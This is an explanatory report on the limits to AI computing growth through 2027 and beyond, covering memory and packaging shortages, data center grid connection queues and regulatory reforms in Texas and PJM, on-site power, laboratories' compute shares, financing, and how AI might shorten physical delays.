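The first and third forecasts differ less than they seem to. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027 but by no more than 5% in each of the last two quarters. Over the whole year, prices would rise by 8% to 31%, much less than in 2026. Stable prices would not end the shortage, because they could settle at a level that many buyers can't afford.

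High prices are expected to reduce consumer demand. TrendForce forecasts that smartphone shipments will fall 7.8% in 2027 and laptop shipments 10.6%, which would free some memory for other uses. But it also expects server shipments to grow 21%.

Chinese companies could add supply. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, includes them among the producers investing heavily, although it still cites forecasts of shortages through at least 2027. Chinese companies could help even without making advanced HBM. If ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's largest DRAM maker, supplied memory for more phones and laptops, Samsung could use more of its own wafers for AI. But American export controls limit the tools that Chinese makers can buy.

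Newcomers find it much harder to sell HBM to Nvidia, because Nvidia has to approve each supplier's product for each generation of chip. Cortex Advisory (2026) argues that this approval now matters more than production capacity, and that a supplier who misses one generation usually has to wait for the next. This explains well how the three makers divide the market, but it explains the overall shortage less well, since Nvidia approved all three for HBM4 in June and they still can't meet demand.

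Chip designers can also use less memory per chip. Since the summer, Nvidia has been considering eight-die stacks instead of twelve-die stacks for its Rubin Ultra chip. The same number of memory dies would then supply 50% more chips. 박 reports that each gigabyte would cost 10% to 20% more, because every stack needs a base die regardless of how much memory it holds. An eight-die stack can have as many data lines as a twelve-die stack of the same generation, so the chip would not have to read memory more slowly, but a laboratory would need more chips to hold a large model.

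SK hynix does not expect this change to reduce demand for HBM much, because customers want to build more AI systems from a limited supply. Software that saves memory could also leave demand largely unchanged. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one byte halves the parameter data the chip has to read, but a laboratory with work waiting would probably use the freed memory to run more models.

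Weaker spending on AI would end the shortage sooner. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) raises the possibility of overcapacity, and some investors already doubt that the boom will last. Samsung's shares fell when it announced a 15-fold rise in profit in October, according to The Irish Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening* (2026). TrendForce does not expect new factories to add much supply until 2028, so the danger of a glut is greatest if spending slows around then or later. Deposits and take-or-pay contracts would protect memory makers from some losses, but would leave AI companies paying for memory they no longer needed.

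## Why does connecting a data center to the grid take years, and can developers avoid the wait?

An H100 AI chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts (MW). Developers now plan sites of 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Quartz (2026) cites a projection by EPRI, the power industry's research institute, that data centers will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from about 4% in 2023.

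The electricity industry calls a very big new customer a large load, but the threshold varies. The US Department of Energy uses 20 MW, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*, while Texas uses 75 MW.

### From application to power

The developer first tells the local utility how much power it wants, where and by when. Engineers at the utility or the grid operator (which runs a region's transmission network) then simulate the network with the new load added. They check whether any line would overheat, whether the voltage would stay steady, and whether the system would keep working after the sudden loss of a line or a power plant.

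New loads often fail the last of these checks, because operators keep enough spare capacity to cover any single failure. If a town uses 500 MW at its peak and has two lines that can carry 600 MW each, only 100 MW more can safely connect, because each line must be able to carry everything if the other fails. A 300 MW data center would need another line, even though the existing two can carry 1,200 MW together and would nearly always have room for it.

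Engineers then design the upgrades and estimate the cost, and someone has to agree to pay. Utilities have traditionally spread the cost of transmission over all their customers, since a new line strengthens the network for everyone. That is harder to justify when a line mainly serves one data center. According to the Belfer Center, a new tariff in Virginia makes large electricity users pay 85% of their transmission capacity costs while they ramp up to full use. The center expects similar rules to spread.

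Once the customer commits money, the utility can order equipment and start building. A data center usually needs its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage and switchgear (circuit breakers and switches) cuts off faulty equipment. Most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver a large power transformer, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. A long new transmission line can take a decade, because the builder has to get land and permits along the whole route.

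Before switching on the power, engineers also have to check how the data center responds to disturbances on the grid. If the voltage dips for a fraction of a second, many data centers switch to backup power to protect their computers, which suddenly reduces demand on the grid. In June 2026 the Texas grid operator reported that four groups of large power users could together stop drawing more than 3.2 GW during one disturbance, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Generators would then be producing far more power than customers were using, which can destabilize the grid.

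Most of these steps happen one after another. A utility won't normally order a transformer for a customer who may withdraw, and the customer won't commit until the studies show what the connection will cost.

### Power plants wait in a queue of their own

New power plants also need grid studies, and they wait in a separate interconnection queue. About 1,500 power plant and battery projects, totaling more than 300 GW, are in the queues for Texas and PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, according to Carbon Direct's *AI Meets the Grid* (2026). Their nominal capacity would meet projected data center demand through 2030, but active projects in the areas where data centers are growing wait three to four years. Renewables and storage also make up 77% of PJM's queue and 87% of the Texas queue, and a gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity over a year than a one-gigawatt data center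 uses.

Delays in connecting new power plants to the grid can hold up data centers, because a new line is little help when the region has too little electricity to send along it. PJM buys capacity by paying generators to be available in a future year. Its July 2026 auction, for the year starting in mid-2028, fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs for reliable service, and only 525 MW of the capacity it bought was new, according to *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026).

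Large loads in turn delay power plant projects. Each new data center changes how power flows through the network, so engineers may have to revise their studies of nearby plants. Both kinds of project also compete for transformers and engineers' time.

Grid operators have started to speed up the queue for new power plants. PJM will consider up to ten fast-track requests a year for two years, from plants of at least 250 MW that can be running within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). In November the federal regulator also approved faster studies for about 125 GW of plants and storage in the Midwest (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). Turbine shortages can still disrupt fast-tracked projects. A $2 billion gas plant already had a place in an earlier PJM fast track, but turbine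 backlogs forced its developer to ask for changes to the project (Howland, 2026, *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*). PJM objected that allowing the changes would be unfair to other developers.

### How long is the wait?

Published waits differ widely, even for the same place. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, most of them served by the utility Dominion Energy. In 2024, Dominion said connections could take up to seven years, up from three to four (Axios, 2024). The longer wait applied only to sites above 100 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024).

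| Place | Reported wait | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia, above 100 MW | Up to 7 years | Dominion Energy, 2024 |
| Northern Virginia, 100 MW | 7 years on average | Electrical Contractor, 2026 |
| Virginia | 10 years | A Google energy executive, March 2026 |
| Slowest US regions | Up to 7 years | CSIS, 2026 |
| Largest European hubs | 7–10 years | Ember, a think tank, 2025 |

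The ten-year figure comes from a conference remark reported in Reuters' *Wait time to connect to the Virginia power grid climbs* (2026). Google builds unusually large sites, so its wait may not be typical.

Data center capacity can keep growing even when the wait for a grid connection is long. Northern Virginia added more than 1 GW in 2025, probably for projects that joined the queue years earlier. The wait determines how soon a company that applies today can get power, while the amount connected each year depends on how quickly utilities build. An AI laboratory that correctly predicted its needs in 2020 and applied then isn't waiting now, but few people at the time expected to need a gigawatt.

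### Why Texas does not have 438 gigawatts of customers

By the middle of 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) had received requests to connect more than 438 GW of large loads to its grid. Almost 90% of the requests came from data centers, according to ERCOT (2026). The total was five times the Texas grid's record demand of 85.5 GW, set in August 2023. By August 2026, the requested total had risen to about 474 GW.

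ERCOT's report for April, as given by Data Center Frontier, shows how little of this was close to being built:

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Met the requirements to proceed | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, but not yet running | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Running | 5.9 | 1.3% |

For many requests, ERCOT knew little more than the size, the date and the rough location. Some had no confirmed point of connection, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. An ERCOT official told the board that some requests may be speculative but others may be stuck in utilities' backlogs, so a project without a study may still be real.

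Double counting also inflates the total. A developer who needs one data center can apply in several places and build wherever approval comes first. The utility AEP Texas now requires applicants to disclose overlapping requests and prove that they control the land and can pay.

The queue exaggerates the surge in demand, but the 31 GW in the last three rows would still be more than a third of the state's record demand.

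PJM's forecasts have shrunk as well. The grid operator had planned a special auction for 6,800 MW of new supply, but after utilities cut their forecasts for large loads, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

Speculative requests delay serious ones when engineers study projects one at a time. In the town with 100 MW to spare, suppose two developers each ask for 100 MW. The engineers study the second request and conclude that it requires a new line, which the second developer must pay for. If the first developer then withdraws, the second no longer needs the line, and the engineers have to redo the study. ERCOT found that each new project could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it. Its old process could handle 40 to 50 projects, and it had 225 new requests,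 according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*.

In June, Texas regulators therefore approved a study called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT will assess all eligible projects together and divide the capacity the grid can support among them. Projects that had finished earlier studies mostly keep the capacity they received. Others may get all they asked for, part of it, or nothing until a later batch. Applicants also have to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to ERCOT (2026), or $25 million for a 500 MW site. That should deter land speculators, but it is a small sum for a company planning to fill the site with GPUs.

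The new process soon ran late. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state to verify data center projects before they could advance, and ERCOT missed its August 7 deadline for sorting the applications. It sent utilities provisional results on September 3, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). A report on the verification is due around December 10, according to Utility Dive. Before the delay, ERCOT planned to finish its analysis by April 9, 2027, take financial commitments in June and publish the final transmission plan that fall. Even on that schedule, developers who met the July 2026 deadline would wait more than a year for the plan, and some would then wait for new lines.

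### What federal regulators have changed

Texas runs its own grid, mostly outside the jurisdiction of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told FERC to speed up connections for large loads outside Texas.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six grid operators it regulates to justify their rules or reform them within 60 days. FERC listed five subjects: faster studies, fair allocation of costs, data centers that share a site with a power plant, new services for customers who can reduce their use, and studies of power plants near large loads. The operators also had 30 days to explain how they would secure enough generation.

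These orders did not themselves change any operator's rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). They also did less than the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). One commissioner, David LaCerte, said that FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

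PJM's first proposal, made on August 13, was to let data centers connect before there was enough new generation to supply them. In return, a new data center of 50 MW or more that had not brought its own supply would have to cut its use before other customers during a shortage. PJM argued that this would protect households during extreme heat or cold.

FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). Most data centers buy their power as retail customers, and states regulate retail service. FERC kept the 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of such customers. Who loses power first is now largely up to the states, according to *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (SEJ, 2026).

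Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five of the six operators had filed broader reforms by mid-November. PJM's proposal goes furthest in combining the queues. PJM would study power plants and large loads together, cutting the projected study time from two years to one, according to PJM (2026). Applicants would get a quick first screening, then have to prove sooner than they do now that they had the money and were ready to build. States would see which upgrades each data center had made necessary, so they could bill the data center for them. Customers willing to limit their power use could connect while construction continued. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that other operators' filings covered flexible loads, rules for customers who bring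 their own supply, and cost transparency.

Amdahl's formula gives a rough estimate of how much PJM's plan could shorten the wait. If a connection needs two years of study and three of construction, halving the study time cuts the total from five years to four, a speed-up of 1.25. PJM acknowledges that the speed of studies is the part its planners can influence. Some customers doubt the plan would save even that much time. John Miller, who directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that the combined queue, which he calls a "mega queue", would slow both new plants and new customers.

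FERC has not yet ruled on PJM's filing. PJM asked for a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027, after a 60-day comment period. Regulators also have to settle who pays for the wider grid upgrades. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that ratepayer advocates from five states complained in July that FERC's June order to PJM left this out. The June orders don't cover regions without a grid operator like PJM, including most of the Southeast. FERC left its separate rulemaking open for those regions, according to White & Case.

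### Europe and China

Europe's older data center hubs are about as congested as Virginia. Ember estimates waits of seven to ten years in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Ireland almost stopped approving new data centers around Dublin, but in December 2025 its regulator began allowing them to connect if they provide generation or storage that can match their demand. This is close to what PJM tried to encourage.

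China builds much more power supply. It added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, several times the record demand of Texas. Most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which generate power only part of the time. Since 2022 the government has also steered data centers toward eight hubs, including some in regions with plentiful power, such as Inner Mongolia and Gansu. Chinese developers have a greater shortage of advanced chips than of electricity.

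### Generating power on site

A developer who can't wait for the grid can build a small power plant next to the data center. The International Energy Agency reported in April 2026 that developers were planning many such plants fueled by natural gas, mostly in the United States, according to Quartz.

The large turbines in ordinary gas power plants are efficient, but manufacturers have sold them years ahead. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of the main makers, had orders and reservations into 2029. Smaller turbines, some derived from jet engines, and piston engines like those in ships have generally been available in one to three years. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, can arrive sooner. In July 2025, Bloom Energy promised to power an entire Oracle data center within 90 days. Fuel cells cost more per megawatt, though, and makers would need much larger factories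 to supply many gigawatt-scale sites that quickly.

On-site plants also need spare machines, because there is no grid to fall back on. Suppose a 100 MW data center uses 10 MW engines and each is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others:

| Engines installed | Share of time with at least 100 MW | Time below 100 MW in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 146 days |
| 12 | 98% | 7 days |
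| 14 | 99.96% | 4 hours |

To get close to the reliability of a grid connection, the developer has to buy 40% more engines than the load requires. Even then, a gas pipeline failure could stop all of them at once.

xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis shows what on-site power can achieve and the trouble it can cause. xAI set up in a disused factory and began training models there in July 2024, when the local grid could supply only a small part of what it needed. Gas turbines on trailers provided most of the rest. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier, approved 150 MW of grid power in November 2024, and a new substation began delivering it in May 2025. The turbines thus gave xAI a head start of about ten months. But xAI ran them without air pollution permits, arguing that temporary units did not need any. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed them, counted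 35 on the site in the spring of 2025. The county issued a permit for 15 in July 2025, a year after training began. Other developers may not get that much time, since residents and regulators now know what to look for.

Batteries can help a site through brief power shortages, but they can't replace a power plant because something has to charge them. A battery must store 400 megawatt-hours to supply 100 megawatts for four hours. Batteries can also smooth the sharp swings in power when thousands of GPUs start and stop calculating together.

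### Using less at the right moments

The town with two 600 MW lines could serve the 300 MW data center immediately if its owner agreed to cut use by 200 MW whenever a line failed during peak demand. At all other times, the lines have enough capacity. This arrangement, called a flexible connection, postpones the need for a new line but doesn't remove the risk that led engineers to ask for one.

Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could take on 76 GW of new load if that load cut its annual use by an average of 0.25% at times of high demand, equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. The estimate covers only generation, so it doesn't show whether local lines, which are often the problem, could carry the power.

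Several grid operators are now writing such arrangements into their rules. In Batch Zero, a data center can connect before all the upgrades are complete if it lets ERCOT automatically reduce its power use when nearby lines become overloaded. Customers who generate some of their own power can count it against the transmission capacity they need. FERC (2026) describes an interim, interruptible service in PJM for data centers that share a site with a power plant. Without this service, a large data center would probably have to wait for every upgrade, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

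AI research is well suited to such deals because engineers can pause a training run for a few hours, and many experiments can wait until the evening. Services for the public are harder to interrupt, although a company can send some requests to data centers elsewhere.

### Going where the power is

Training runs and experiments don't need to be near users, so developers can look for places with spare lines or generation. Old factories and retired power plants often already have strong grid connections. The advantage lasts only until others notice it, as in Texas, which attracted developers because connections there were quicker than in Virginia and now has the queue described above.

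Developers can also build smaller sites. A site just under the Texas threshold of 75 MW could hold about 53,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. That is too few for the largest training runs unless engineers link several sites, which slows the exchange of data between chips. But laboratories use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, and most experiments would fit easily in such a site. A shortage of gigawatt connections should therefore limit the largest runs more than it limits research in general.

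### Is power a cost or a hard stop?

Electricity makes up a small part of what AI computing costs. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 used a middle price of $2.12 for an hour on an H100. At an illustrative 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs

1.4 kilowatts × $0.07 ≈ $0.10 per hour

That is about 5% of the price. If on-site generation tripled the cost of power, an hour on the GPU would cost only about 9% more. A year's delay costs far more, because one megawatt runs about 714 H100s, which would earn $13.3 million in that year at the same hourly price if customers used them all the time. On these numbers, an AI company should be willing to pay almost anything for power, so people who hold this view conclude that suppliers will find a way to sell it.

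Some deals fit this argument well. According to Gayed, Google agreed in October 2026 to buy 890 MW of new output from Constellation's existing nuclear plants, and Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion in upgrading them. That comes to $4.8 million per megawatt, which the GPUs powered by that megawatt would earn in about four and a half months.

The first of Constellation's upgrades should be ready by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032. A buyer can pay more to get a turbine or a transformer sooner, but if the factories are already full, another buyer has to wait longer. High prices encourage manufacturers to add capacity, but like the makers of memory chips, they worry that their factories will sit idle when the boom ends.

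Market rules also stop AI companies from outbidding everyone else. PJM caps the price in its capacity auctions because every customer in the region pays it, including households. The July auction ended at the cap of $325 per megawatt-day. In a simulation without the cap, the price was about $555. That would have cost a data center only about one more cent per kilowatt-hour, but it would have raised the whole region's bill from $16.4 billion to nearly $30 billion. Many other customers in the region could not have afforded the higher price, which AI companies could easily have paid. Private contracts like Google's avoid this problem if they add new supply and don't take existing power from others.

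This evidence suggests that a company planning four or five years ahead can get the power it needs by paying for it, while one that wants a gigawatt next year may struggle to get it even if it is willing to pay. On-site power and flexible connections shorten the wait for companies that can get the equipment and the permits. Whether a shorter wait speeds up AI also depends on having the chips ready when the power arrives.

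Local opposition could make permits harder to get. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and on-site gas turbines add to the pollution.

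These votes cover a tiny fraction of the country, and places that have had a dispute over a data center are more likely than others to hold a vote. Developers can still build elsewhere, but a developer who loses a site has to find another, apply again and wait for new studies.

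## How fast can the supply of AI computing grow, and which limit comes first?

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This growth came despite shortages of packaging, memory and power. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents.

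Growth has probably slowed since. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at 2.5-fold, growth of the whole stock will drift down to the same rate, because recent additions make up most of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. Extending the trend, and ignoring chips that go out of use, gives:

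| Year | Added, millions of H100-equivalents | Stock at year-end, millions | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6-fold |

Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. By contrast, the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

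Suppliers can add capacity by making more chips or faster ones. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). At that pace, increasing total computing capacity 2.5-fold a year takes 56% more chips each year. TrendForce forecasts a 54% increase for 2027. Sustaining that growth looks harder in 2028. If TSMC's reported plans hold, its average packaging capacity will rise about 65% in 2027 but only 39% in 2028, and larger chips each use more of that capacity. Using less precise numbers in AI calculations has been an easy way to make chips faster, but designers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

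### Why the scarcest part sets the output

A chip designer can't make up for missing memory with extra packaging. For a given design, the parts go together in fixed proportions. Suppose a chip needs two processor dies, one package and eight memory stacks, and suppliers can make 12 million dies, 5 million packages and 36 million stacks in a year. Then

chips = the smallest of 12/2, 5/1 and 36/8 million = 4.5 million

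Memory is the first limit on chip output. If memory makers produce 30% more stacks, there will be enough for 5.85 million chips, but packaging will limit output to 5 million, an increase of only 11%.

The same thing happened in 2025, when TSMC eased the packaging shortage and memory became the limit. Epoch AI expects memory to stay scarce through 2027 and advanced wafers to become a more serious problem. Big customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and even its lithography machines. That could increase the supply of memory later, but not in time for next year's chips.

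Electricity limits how many finished chips can run. By OpenAI's figures, the company added 1.3 GW of data center power and about 1.36 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or just under one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent. At that ratio, if chips keep getting 40% more energy-efficient each year, the additions in the table above would need roughly 23 GW in 2026 and 41 GW in 2027. The world can build that much generation, since China built 400 GW in 2024, but much of it is far from where American AI companies want to build.

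Memory is therefore the most likely limit on the number of AI chips made in 2027, followed closely by packaging and 3-nanometer wafers. A company that has secured its chips but not a site is limited first by power.

### What an order placed in December 2026 would bring

The largest data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The table compares this with the other waits, and its last column is counted from December 2026.

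| What a company orders | Lead time | Source and date | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging line | 7–9 months for tools, about a year to the first chips | Chen, July 2026 (tools) | Around the end of 2027 |
| Data center shell, including fitting out | Under 2 years | Epoch AI, November 2026 | By late 2028 |
| Memory factory | At least 2 years | CIGI, undated | December 2028 or later |
| Grid connection, slowest US regions | Up to 7 years | CSIS, 2026 | As late as December 2033 |

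A new factory for processor dies takes longer than one for memory. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says it takes two to three years to build and another one to two to raise output, with "no shortcuts" (SemiWiki). A factory ordered now would reach full production between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. TSMC has already started on some factories. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* lists a 3-nanometer factory in Tainan due in the first half of 2027 and one in Japan due in 2028, but still forecasts tight supply for about three years.

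If a laboratory orders chips in mid-December 2026 and every supplier has a free slot, the chips could be running between May and July 2027. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before. Packaging would therefore start in early February, and the chips would ship in early April. They would then need to be installed, which the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 took about three months, and later that year said took weeks.

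Few buyers could follow that schedule, because memory makers have already sold most of their 2027 output. A laboratory without a reservation would have to wait or take over another buyer's. An extra packaging line wouldn't help, because its packages would need memory too. A memory factory begun in December 2026 would make its first stacks at the end of 2028 at the earliest, and chips using them would be running in the spring of 2029.

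The laboratory's builders could clear land for a new site while all this went on. To open in December 2028, they would have to finish the roof by early July, because Epoch AI allows another 150 days for fitting out, installing racks and connecting the network. Construction times vary more for very large sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW. The low end is xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site. In a slow grid region, the finished building could go without a grid connection for five years, unless the developer generated its own power.

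A site can open only when all of these pieces are ready. Developers try hard to avoid delays because they are expensive. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that losing a year costs a 100 MW American data center over $500 million, more than 5% of its lifetime value. But most of the computing that starts up in 2027, and much of it in 2028, will come from orders that companies have already placed, so spending more now mainly affects who gets that computing.

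### How one laboratory can grow faster than the world

The leading laboratories use a smaller share of the world's AI computing than their prominence suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five of them rented or used in December 2025. The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then, a figure that allows three months between a chip's sale and its use.

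| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, millions | 90% range | Share of world computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

If chips take six months to go into use, only 12 million were running and OpenAI's share was nearly 15%, so Epoch AI estimates the share at 10% to 15%. The world's other chips run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image generators and other systems.

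OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and it has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Growth this fast was a surprise, and OpenAI's budget so far shows no sign of the slowdown that Epoch AI projected in September 2025. Epoch AI argued that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar stock of computing at OpenAI from around 2030 to around 2035. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected faster growth, with the leading company reaching 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. OpenAI would reach that range if its computing power grew 2.9- to 3.4-fold a year from its 2025 level.

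A laboratory can only outgrow the world for so long:

share after *t* years = share today × (laboratory's growth / world's growth)^*t*

In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing. If their computing grows fourfold a year while the world's stock grows threefold, their share doubles in about two and a half years. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, their share doubles in a year and a half, and by the spring of 2029 they would need every AI chip on Earth. Their growth has to slow well before then.

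The fastest way for a laboratory to gain a larger share of AI computing is to rent data centers that already exist. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using a few months earlier. But the deal added no chips to the world's supply. As laboratories competed for capacity, the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of the year. Much of the world's capacity also isn't for rent at any given moment. OpenAI, for example, mostly rents on long contracts, according to Epoch AI, so its rivals can't get those chips for years.

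### Taking chips from users

A laboratory can also increase its research compute within weeks by moving chips it already controls away from serving customers. The most it can gain is

largest possible increase = 1 / research's present share

OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Moving a fifth of the users' chips to research would have given its researchers 20% more computing, and moving all of them would have doubled it. A laboratory whose computing quadruples each year already doubles it every six months, so cutting off every customer would give its researchers a one-time gain equal to about half a year of growth.

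Milder steps free some chips without turning customers away. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes companies setting usage limits, sending easy questions to cheaper models and making a smaller model the default. Newer hardware also helps, because chips are improving faster at running AI agents than at raw arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

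Growing demand gives laboratories a reason to keep chips serving customers instead of moving them to research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold. A laboratory that turned customers away would lose revenue just as its computing bills were rising, and it would lose some of those customers to competitors. It also can't move chips that a cloud company runs on its behalf. A big shift toward research therefore seems most likely if a laboratory believes that faster research is worth more than a few months of sales.

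### Could money run out first?

Revenue also matters because laboratories borrow against it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The Information combines such costs with a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of demand by 2030, estimates a total cost approaching $7 trillion, and concludes that capital has become a tighter limit than computing. Some sites cost less per gigawatt than Huang's figure. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned at about 1.2 GW, needs $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

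Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and uses Anthropic as an example. In November 2025 the company announced $50 billion of infrastructure when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion. A separate company borrows $34.5 billion to buy Google's processors, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from the lease payments. Broadcom, which supplies the processors, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Five more projects have borrowed $15.2 billion for data centers, with similar support from Google.

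This is good evidence that lenders will finance a fast-growing laboratory, but they relied mostly on the credit of a supplier, Broadcom. Only $4.5 billion of the chip loan, or 13%, has no Broadcom guarantee, and that part pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. The lenders and Broadcom hope to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028. If Broadcom guaranteed as much for every gigawatt as it did for the first, its guarantees would total up to $600 billion.

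Money should become a tighter limit as spending grows. Capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends more on borrowing. If AI investment reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and then grows 70% a year, as these companies' spending has, it will be $4.9 trillion in 2030, more than 4% of today's world output. Even that would not keep the leading laboratories' computing growing fourfold a year once they were using most of the world's chips. Investment would then have to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model, where higher output pays for more computing. Until that happens, money looks likely to become a limit at the end of the decade, after memory and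 power.

### Could AI shorten the physical delays?

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which better AI could lead to still better AI. Each has its own lag, and Forethought gives rough odds that each could, by itself, make progress accelerate once AI did all the work involved:

| What AI improves | Work it would take over | Main lag | Chance of acceleration |
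|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI laboratories | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the toolmaker ASML | Many months, to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, with robots | Years, to build factories | 80% |

The odds leave out regulation and conflict. They rise down the table because they depend on how much extra output comes from extra input. Progress accelerates if doubling the input more than doubles the output, since each doubling then arrives sooner than the one before. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Forethought expects fewer doublings from extra thinking alone, and fewer still as chips approach physical limits, but still more than one. In production,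 twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in their design makes output more than double.

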